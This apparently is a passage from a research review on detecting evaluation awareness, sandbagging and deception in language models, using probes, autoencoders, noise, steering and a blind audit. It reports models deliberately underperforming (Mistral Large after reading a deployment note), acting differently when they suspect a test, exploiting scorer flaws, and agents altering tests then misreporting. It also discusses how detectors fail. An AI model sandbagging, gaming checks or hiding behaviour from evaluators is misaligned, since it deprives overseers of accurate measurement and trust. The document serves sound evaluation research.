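Purely behavioural measures can disagree as well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, in 12.7% of cases against 26.5% without written reasoning, and 17.1% against 36.3% with it. But when the researchers directly asked the models to tell tests from real use, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better, by two to three percentage points in some settings.

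An evaluator who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. Mentions are also weak evidence of what a model will do, since the models often raised the possibility of a test and then carried on as if the task were real.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can detect only a property that someone thought to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders produce a written description of an activation without being given a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations of a single token and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor,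 receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original numbers. The researchers train both to reduce the error:

error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the list of activations, V(h) is the verbaliser's text and R(V(h)) is the list reconstructed from that text. The vertical bars stand for the distance between h and R(V(h)). The idea is that if the activations can be recovered from the text, the text must contain much of the information in them.

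This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalisers drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from ordinary language. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to better reconstructions, raises this to 60 to 80%.

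Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the answer began, which suggested a fault in the training data. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples strongly corroborate the descriptions because they exist independently of the autoencoder.

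In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, but the model gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an answer, also showed that the model had relied mainly on its own earlier result.

There is no direct way to check whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from real programming work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Steering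 the model towards evaluation awareness raised this share, and more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged, although several of those differences were within the noise.

These checks support comparisons between evaluations, but the percentages themselves mean little. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, false alarms alone would make about 40% of transcripts count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, apparently because few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

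Individual descriptions are often wrong in their details. One description of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text that the model had read. The patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked in the same way.

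The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may add plausible inferences that the activation doesn't contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do. The first-stage summaries could also bias the descriptions, because the researchers asked Claude to imagine what a model would be thinking about as it read each text.

The descriptions also depend on which layer is read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a model organism that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. An autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that referred to those flaws as a known phenomenon. One for a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned the particular habits the model had learned, but did not refer to the flaws that way.

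Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to write one for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They use the descriptions mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means.

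## What does intervening on a model reveal?

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so evaluators also change one thing about the model, keep the questions and scoring the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. If a chemistry score rises from 30% to 70% after a change that couldn't have taught the model any chemistry, the model probably knew the chemistry already.

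This reasoning only works if the intervention changes what it is supposed to change. The easiest way to make a model think it is in real use is to tell it so, but this often fails. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told several models that they were deployed, then asked whether the conversation was a test. In 15 to 55% of cases, the models still answered that it was. Evaluators therefore also intervene on the network itself, by training it, adding noise to it or steering it.

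### Training on correct examples

An evaluator can train a model briefly on a few correct answers and test it on other questions. A few examples can't teach a whole subject, so a sharp rise in the score suggests that the model already had the ability.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could recover hidden ability, using models whose hidden ability they knew. They first trained each model to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then trained it on correct answers to prompts without the password, and compared its new score on such prompts with its score when given the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general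 knowledge, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

When many of the example answers were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, training never raised its score to the level it reached with the password, however many examples it saw. This is a problem for very capable models, because people may be unable to write answers as good as the model's own. If evaluators can recognise a good answer but not write one, they can use reinforcement learning to reward the model's better attempts. This often worked too, as long as the model was first trained on examples that were not too poor.

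Later results are more mixed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four Mistral models that other researchers had trained to hide an ability. Two were password-locked, and the other two were trained with a method called circuit breaking. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the two models.

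| Intervention | Password-locked models | Circuit-broken models |
|---|---|---|
| Putting five solved examples in the prompt | 58% and 51% | 27% and 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% and 50% | 61% and 25% |
| Training all the weights on correct answers | 28% and 18% | 58% and 29% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16% and 16% | 0% and 0% |

On the password-locked models, training recovered much less than changing the prompt. The benchmarks in this study are multiple-choice, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed the most training examples, so a larger training set might have recovered more. The results also varied a lot between training runs. One password-locked model averaged 28% over five runs, with a spread of 17 points either way, so a single failed run is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

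A higher score after training can be ambiguous, because training may teach the model something new as well as reveal what it was hiding. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test in which training on one example restored the sandbagging models' hidden ability but sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing. An evaluator who wants to know what a malicious user could get from the model with a little training can use the higher score without knowing where it came from. But to tell whether the model was sandbagging, she needs to know how much the same training improves a comparable honest model.

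### Adding random noise

Adding random noise to a model's weights can't teach it chemistry, because the noise contains no information about chemistry. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added such noise to look for sandbagging. They expected it to lower the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, the noise might disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability, which would raise the score.

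They tried 100 strengths of noise with five different sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise strength. A model that scores 40% without noise and peaks at 60% has a ratio m/b of 1.5. Ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models.

In most of these tests, the researchers had told the model to do badly or trained it to. One exception was Mistral Large, which they told to do its best on a set of mathematics problems. The model found a developer's note in the test files saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved only 20 of 30 problems, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was giving a wrong answer on purpose. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30 without mentioning the note's incentives in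 their reasoning. Noise can't supply the solutions to ten mathematics problems, so this is good evidence that the model could already solve them.

The ratio is a less reliable guide, since it depends heavily on the model's starting score. An honest model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, even if noise made it perfect. A model that follows an instruction to answer wrongly may score 5% on four-option questions, well below the 25% it would get by guessing. If noise only turned its deliberate errors into random guesses, the ratio would be 5, although the model would have shown no knowledge. The model with the ratio of 10.3 must have started below 10%, so some of its improvement may have come from random guessing. A fairer comparison would use an equally weak honest model.

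Noise has also done worse in later tests on models trained to hide an ability. Taylor and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the scores of models they had told to sandbag. But for two models trained to underperform, the average ratio was only 1.09 on tasks where they underperformed, compared with 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Scores often rose even when the researchers supplied the password, so an evaluator couldn't tell a hidden ability from ordinary variation. Noise was also the worst method on all four trained models in the comparison by Niyigaba and colleagues. But Tice and colleagues found ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 for two password-locked models, so the result seems to depend on how a model learned to hide its ability.

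An evaluator who has no correct examples to train on can still try adding noise to the model. A large jump in its score, to well above the guessing rate, would be strong evidence of a hidden ability, but if the score doesn't rise, she has learned very little.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried a more targeted disruption of attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. They recorded the heads' activity when a model was answering honestly and when it was instructed to sandbag, and looked for heads that became less connected to their usual group. They then set the output of those heads to zero just before the model answered.

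Switching off the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number at random did on average, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads. The random comparisons included heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Switching off the selected heads lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The choice of heads therefore matters, at least for models instructed to sandbag. For the four models trained to hide an ability, switching off heads added at most 1.4 points to the gains from changing the prompt.

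### Steering

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction the researcher adds, and λ sets how much of v to add. A negative λ pushes the model away from the property that v is supposed to represent.

The direction often comes from the same calculation as a probe. In the earlier example with two activations, the "yes" texts averaged (3, 1) and the "no" texts (1, 2), so v = (2, −1). If the current activations are (3, 1) and λ is −1, the new activations are (1, 2), the average for the "no" texts. With λ at −3, they would be (−3, 4), far from either average. A model pushed that far may produce nonsense, so researchers have to find a λ that changes the model's behaviour while keeping its output coherent.

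Steering appeals to evaluators mainly because it might show how a model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. To find out whether it does, they need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know.

### The type-hint models

Hua and colleagues (2026) made such a model organism by training a model to use type hints mainly when it classified its situation as a test. Type hints are short notes in Python code that specify what kind of value a variable holds. They are harmless, easy to count, and optional.

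The researchers then steered the model away from a direction associated with evaluation. According to Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, this made the model behave more as it did in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a sign that it was being tested. The result is encouraging because Hua and colleagues knew how the model behaved in deployment and could compare its steered behaviour with that. Evaluators can't make this comparison for a new model before its release.

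In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used the same behaviour to ask whether stopping a model from mentioning a test also stops it from behaving differently in one. They trained two models to use type hints more often in test-like contexts, then had the models regenerate parts of their written reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. Both models still used type hints more often in test-like contexts than in deployment-like ones. The gap was 7.0 percentage points for the larger model, a version of Nemotron, and 65.3 points for the smaller one, a version of Qwen3.5.

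The researchers also trained probes on texts unrelated to programming. Once the mentions were gone, these probes could still use the models' activations to tell the two contexts apart, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. An evaluator who only read the reasoning would have missed the effect.

It is less clear that the remaining behaviour comes from anything like a belief about being tested, because the models may have learned to link type hints directly to the style of test-like prompts. The probe scores don't settle this, and the model with the much larger gap in behaviour had the weaker probe signal. Both models were trained to behave this way, so the study shows that a model can respond to a test without mentioning it, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models do.

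Mentioning a test may still have some effect on behaviour. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* steered another model organism with a direction for recognising the situation. The model behaved more as it did in tests, without a matching rise in how often it mentioned a test. But in a further experiment, mentions appeared to reinforce the change in behaviour.

### Steering in Anthropic's system cards

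Anthropic has used steering on its own models before release and reported the results in system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in the company's tests, but an internal analysis found that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Baek and colleagues note that it misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the activations related to that awareness. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a similar intervention modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to the model).

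These results give reason to suspect that the ordinary tests made the models look somewhat safer than they are. They don't show how often the models would misbehave in real use, because any estimate would depend on the strength of the steering, and nobody knows which strength, if any, matches the state of a model talking to an ordinary user. A model might also detect the change to its activations and respond as if it were being tested.

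The directions may not work on other companies' models either. The study of unverbalised awareness tested four strategies from Claude's cards on Kimi-K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. Only one, based on the difference between fictional and real situations, changed how aware the model was of being evaluated, and it also changed how harmful the model was.

### When a direction does more than its name suggests

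An intervention is confounded when it changes behaviour through something other than the property it is named after. Changing a direction called "evaluation awareness" might also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, or disturb the network enough to cause mistakes. Misbehaviour would then rise even if the model suspected a test as much as before.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, and steering it away from evaluation awareness raises the rate to 10%. Steering it by the same amount in a random direction raises the rate to 6%. So 4 of the 8 points come from disturbing the model at all and only the other 4 are specific to the direction, which means the evaluator can't conclude that suspicion of a test was preventing misbehaviour in 8% of runs.

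Even those 4 points are uncertain. If she did 500 runs under each condition, the 95% interval for the difference between 10% and 6% would extend from about 0.6 to 7.4 points. With 100 runs each, it would include zero. Random directions also differ in their effects, so she should try several. If some of them raised misbehaviour to 10% or more, the awareness direction's effect would not be unusual. And if the 4-point difference is real, she still has to ask whether it comes from the model's awareness or from something else that the direction changes.

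Feng and colleagues tried to answer that question for refusals by studying individual neurons, the network's single units, instead of one direction. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, they looked for neurons whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and other sentences in the same piece of reasoning. They held those neurons at their average value for the other sentences. On several benchmarks, and in three versions of another model as well, holding 5,000 neurons fixed reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests.

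The missing mentions couldn't fully explain the drop in refusals. On questions where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons fixed still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. With the same number of random neurons held fixed, the rate was 54.5%, so about 8 points of the 10-point drop were specific to the neurons the researchers had selected.

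Next, they repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that lies along a direction associated with refusal. The model mentioned tests about as rarely as before, yet roughly half of the lost refusals came back. The researchers' breakdown of the total drop in refusals on one benchmark was as follows:

| Route from the neurons to fewer refusals | Share of the drop |
|---|---|
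| Direct effect on refusal | 48–57% |
| Missing mentions of a test | 4–10% |
| Weaker unspoken awareness, plus any other internal change | 39–47% |

Unspoken awareness could therefore account for at most the amount in the last row. The intervention did lower the score of a probe for evaluation awareness by 1.98 before the model had written anything. But intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of that drop may have nothing to do with the neurons the researchers selected.

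If the directions in Anthropic's system cards overlap with refusal in the same way, part of the extra misbehaviour comes from weaker refusals, and the steered models would look worse than the ones people use. The breakdown covers only QwQ-32B, so that share could be very different for Claude. The breakdown still suggests starting with a weak intervention. When Feng and colleagues held only 1,000 neurons fixed, mentions of a test fell significantly while refusals stayed close to their original level.

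A direction's name can also be wrong or too specific. Baek and colleagues wanted to know whether models behave better in tests because they are scheming (hiding their own goals) or because they are sycophantic (giving researchers what they seem to expect). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features in GPT-OSS-20B related to each explanation. They then steered the model with each set of features and measured how well it distinguished prompts written in the style of an AI researcher from those in the style of an ordinary user.

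The sycophancy features and the scheming features improved the model's performance by similar amounts. An evaluator who had tried only the scheming features might have concluded that scheming makes models more alert to tests, but the experiment supports the same conclusion about sycophancy equally well. To measure awareness, the researchers had told the model to add type hints whenever it suspected an evaluation, so a feature that merely made it follow instructions more carefully could also have raised its score.

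Steering a model's awareness of a test both up and down can reveal confounding. If awareness makes the model less harmful, more of it should reduce harm and less should increase it. In the experiments on Kimi-K2.5, a new steering direction could raise or lower the model's stated awareness, but harm fell at every strength the researchers tried. At least some of that reduction must have come from something other than greater awareness.

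## How is an estimator checked when the true value is hidden?

To calculate a detector's AUROC, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. For a chemistry test, they can look the answers up. For deception or sandbagging, they first have to decide what was going on inside the model, which is what the detector is meant to detect. They can label examples by some other method and hope the labels are right, or they can build models with a known property and test whether investigators who haven't been told the property can discover it.

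### The labelling problem

Three researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector for strategic deception, because so many apparent cases of deception have another explanation. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome.

Some deception is a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, simply because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player, however, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, the model misleads Alice, but it is probably closer to the dog than to the poker player. A benchmark that counts it as deceptive will make a detector of strategic deception look worse than it is.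 To tell the cases apart, researchers have to change the situation, for example by making the user openly sceptical, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as a strategic deceiver's would.

Role-play causes a second kind of doubt. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering expression. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but the model may have been playing a character, like an actor who speaks false lines on stage without lying to the audience.

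The researchers asked several models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly found them much less plausible than instructions taken from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. But the question itself may have raised that suspicion, so we can't tell how the model understood the scene while playing its part. We also can't tell this for the insider-trading test on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported good results for their deception probe. In that test the model plays a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, and perhaps it deceives its manager only as an actor playing a role would.

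A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona, and it also worked when Gemini had been told to pretend to be Qwen. The researchers conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so its claim was honest, even though anyone who knows the truth would label it a lie. However, Gemini might just have been following instructions in both cases, since an instruction to pretend leaves more room for stopping than one that states a fact.

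Labels can also be wrong because of how a benchmark assigns them. MASK checks each answer against a single fact. In one scenario, a model working for a church admitted that the staff knew about the rodents in the building. That was the fact being checked, so the answer counted as honest, even though the model also invented several reassuring details, such as that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. Errors like this matter less for comparing the overall honesty of different models, which MASK was designed to do, than for testing a detector on single answers.

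The clearest labels come from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, the label is hard to dispute. But this method labels silent deception as honesty, and silent deception is where evaluators most need a detector. Every example labeled deceptive also contains text about deceiving, so a probe that only detects such text will score as well as one that detects deception.

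The DeepMind researchers still consider these labels sound for 2025 models, which struggled to carry out complicated plans without writing them down. But Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) note in *Telling FIBS* that models can do more and more without written reasoning, and that developers have several times accidentally put pressure on that reasoning during training.

### Ways around the problem

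Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent. They try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model itself believes to be false, and accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation clearly establishes the fact, for example in the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model states the fact when the researchers remove a pressure to deny it and change as little else as possible.
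- The model did well in training that it couldn't have done well in without learning the fact.

They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. They relied almost entirely on the first kind of evidence, because anyone can check it by reading the conversation. When they had Claude Fable 5 review the labels, it disagreed with about 0.74% of them. Because the reviewer worked from a similar definition, this low rate shows that the labels follow the definition consistently, but it is little evidence of whether the definition captures belief.

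Their most interesting test uses two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so nobody could tell from the text which denial was the lie. A probe that reads several layers and many tokens at once separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

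This is much better evidence than a high score on instructed lies, because the probe had learned from other conversations and couldn't have memorised the difference between the two models. The comparison leaves open one other explanation, which is that a goal learned in training might produce unusual activations whenever the conversation mentions it, whether the model admits or denies it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises objections that apply to falsehoods as much as to deception. It is unclear whether a line spoken in a role-play is a falsehood. Removing the pressure to deny a fact means changing the prompt, which may also change the model's belief, as the Qwen case suggests. A falsehood detector will also miss a model that misleads people with true statements. Evaluators can partly address this by asking the model afterwards whether it did anything the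 user hadn't asked for, then checking that answer for falsehood.

Researchers can also give a model a belief by training it on invented documents in which some claim is true, then have it lie about that claim. The training doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so they have to test for it as they would for any other belief, mostly by asking the model. If they have also trained the model to hide the belief, asking no longer works, and they need a belief that shows in the model's other behaviour.

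Researchers can also study software agents at work, where what an agent does may contradict what it says. An agent might change a test so that its code passes, then report that the code works. This evidence is useful whatever we call the behaviour. But behaviour in real work has many more innocent explanations than a response to a laboratory prompt, and the agent may only be repeating something that earned a reward in training.

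Researchers can also train a detector on simple lies and hope that it works on strategic ones. The DeepMind researchers object that, without reliable examples of strategic deception, nobody could show that this had worked, though they don't claim that it will fail.

Their most attractive suggestion doesn't require anyone to label individual statements as true or false. Two equally good players meet repeatedly in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If that player's share of wins rises from 50% to 60% over several hundred games, the detector is providing useful information. The researchers warn that a detector could learn a feature of the game instead. In Werewolf, the werewolves do most of the lying, so a detector that only identified werewolves would do nearly as well as one that detected lies. Testing the detector on other games would expose this. They also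 found that current models might struggle to lie without private written reasoning, in which case a player who could read that reasoning might do better than one with a probe.

I expect statements that a model makes knowing they are false to be the most practical target for most evaluators, because evaluators can check many of the labels themselves. They will still need to know how else the false statements differ from the true ones.

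### When the prompt gives the answer away

Researchers usually obtain deceptive answers by telling a model to deceive. This can cause information leakage, in which a detector learns to recognise the instruction instead of the deception. Running the detector only on the answer doesn't prevent this, because the activations at each token depend on all the text before it, including the instruction. A detector that relies on the instruction will fail on models that deceive without being told to, which is where it is most needed.

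Kumar checked for leakage using examples in which the prompt told the model to lie but the model answered correctly. These made up 29 to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive in his main dataset. A probe that detects lies should score them lower than real lies. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.999 on the correct answers and 0.998 on the lies. For the 27-billion-parameter version, it was 0.998 and 1.000. The probe scored examples as deceptive if the prompt called for deception, whether or not the model lied.

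Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting an intention to lie that the model failed to carry out, but I think the prompt is the simpler explanation. The probe for the larger model also did far worse than guessing (AUROC 0.147) on a different dataset, in which models contradict what they appear to believe.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested lie detectors for two models. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when the models were instructed to deceive, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 when the models deceived without instruction. A score of 0.53 is hardly better than guessing. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because unprompted deception may also be milder or harder to label.

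An overall score would almost completely hide this failure. For the larger model, only 122 of 2,928 deceptive answers were unprompted, about 4%. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 on the other 96% and 0.53 on the unprompted answers, its overall AUROC is still 0.96. Evaluators should ask for the result on unprompted cases separately, even if there are few of them.

Leakage would also help explain why Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions affected a probe's performance far more than the choice of layer did. But different instructions may also produce different kinds of deception, so their result is weaker evidence of leakage than Kumar's.

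A better test includes honest behaviour under the same instruction. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran such a test on software agents that had a hidden task alongside their official one. The probe had to flag the steps that served the hidden task. The agent's earlier steps counted as negative cases, although the agent had already received the secret instruction, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged them too. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. The negative cases also included runs without any secret instruction, so detecting the instruction could still have helped somewhat.

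### How many alarms are right?

Even with perfect labels and no leakage, a detector that does well in tests can raise mostly false alarms in use. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are sandbagged, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are sandbagged, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. So 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

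In general,

share of alarms that are right = cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the base rate (the share of cases that are really positive), c is the share of positive cases that the detector catches, and f is the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags. Researchers often test a detector on a set in which half the cases are positive. At that base rate, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be right, but with p at 0.1%, fewer than 2% would be. AUROC doesn't depend on p, so an evaluator can't detect this drop from it.

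The detector is still useful for screening. By reading 585 answers instead of 10,000, the evaluator would find 90% of the sandbagged answers, and only about 0.1% of the answers she skipped would be sandbagged. She could also run a second detector on the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 77% of the answers flagged by both would be sandbagged, but the figure would stay at 15% if it made the same mistakes as the first.

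For a hidden property, nobody knows the base rate. An evaluator might try to work it out from the number of alarms:

p = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

With 5.85% of answers flagged, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the correct 1%. But the evaluator has to know the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If she believed it was 4%, she would estimate from the same alarms that 2.2% of answers were sandbagged. If she believed it was 5.85%, she would estimate that none were. False-alarm rates easily vary by a percentage point from one kind of text to another, so a count of alarms is a very poor estimate of how common a rare property is.

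The number of false alarms also depends on the threshold, and AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by software agents. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Even a 2% rate produces many false alarms when an agent takes many turns. If false alarms were independent, about a third of harmless 20-turn runs would contain at least one.

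The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of their runs. In effect, the probe evaluated transcripts, so its score can't show what Gemini itself represented during the runs.

### A blind audit

In practice, investigators have to choose methods, interpret conflicting results and reach a verdict on a whole model. The sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested all three at once. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A "blue team" of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how any of the five were trained.

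Both sandbagging models were password-locked, and the rules required their scores to rise by at least ten percentage points on some test when the red team supplied the password. This gave the referee a reliable answer to compare with the investigators' verdicts. The benign models could score at most five points below the models they came from. The red team also trained some of the models to mislead detectors.

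The investigators couldn't compare the five models with one another, since real evaluators may have only one model to examine. For reference, they had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be honest. They had to state how likely each of the five was to be sandbagging, overall and on each test. The tests covered reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, cybersecurity challenges and noughts and crosses.

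The teams first played a trial game with five easier models. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other, and made no false accusations. In the first phase of the main game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 and could also train the models. It got no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

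| Model | What it was | Stated chance of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on cybersecurity only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model out of five in the first phase and two out of five in the second. Calling every model benign would have scored three. After the first phase, the team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

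The percentages probably exaggerate the investigators' confidence. To win, the investigators had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, so they had little reason to report 70% even if they believed it. The count of correct verdicts is also crude. In the second phase, Maple and Oak both received 49%, which counted as right for one and wrong for the other.

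Even the correct verdict in the first phase was partly luck. The investigators thought it 75% likely that Oak was sandbagging on the cybersecurity challenges, after different prompts raised its score by eight points. But they thought it 92% likely that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning test, where it wasn't.

Most of their mistakes in this phase came from prompts and transcripts. They tried sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Benign models often improved at least as much as Cedar, and different models responded to different prompts, so the reference model did not help them decide which improvements were surprising.

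The transcripts contained too many things that could look suspicious. An automated analyst suggested that Baobab, which had answered 49.9% of the science questions correctly, might have aimed for a score close to half. Yew was essentially the same model as the reference, but the investigators had expected it to be more capable, so when it repeated commands that had already failed, they took this as a sign of sandbagging.

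### The deception probe in the audit

The investigators also used linear probes much like the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe was right about Cedar, whose probe scores were high on many of the tests compared with both ordinary conversations and the reference model. None of the other models showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when they supplied the password, even after accounting for whether its answers were correct.

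The investigators nevertheless gave Cedar a 25% chance of sandbagging, because they didn't trust the probe. They had tested it on held-out examples of the kind used to train it, and had checked that its scores rose when they told a model to underperform. Neither check convinced them that the probe had picked up the right property. Their doubts were reasonable, because Kumar's results show that a probe can pass the first check by detecting an instruction, and the second check also uses an instruction. In noughts and crosses, the probe tended to give higher deception scores to games Cedar played correctly than to games in which it blundered, which remains odd.

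The investigators dropped the probe for Oak after the second check, because its scores did not rise as they told the model to underperform more. Later analysis supported this decision, since the scores were also no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had its password. Dropping the probe left the investigators with one less source of evidence, but it kept them from treating a low score as a sign of honesty.

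The investigators decided whether a model's test scores were high by comparing them with its scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. This misled them about Maple, which looked deceptive until they used a larger and more varied set. A baseline like this has to resemble the tests, or the scores may differ for reasons unrelated to deception. It also has to consist of texts on which the model isn't deceiving anyone, which is hard to guarantee for a model under suspicion. If the model deceives on the baseline as well, its test scores will look normal.

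The probe also raised many false alarms on models that the red team had trained to mislead detectors. The investigators could see which passages caused the false alarms but had no good way to correct for them.

Probes for one kind of deception often fail on another, so after the game the researchers trained a new probe on sandbagging itself, using examples from the small reference model. It was about as useful as the old one. It gave Cedar raised scores on the cybersecurity challenges and noughts and crosses, but it missed Cedar's sandbagging on the reasoning test and failed to catch Oak.

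### Training on a single correct example

In the second phase, the investigators trained models on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, then measured how much the trained models' scores rose on the rest of the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, and rose most where it had been hiding the most. The investigators raised their estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. Maple improved little, and they lowered their estimate for it to 49%.

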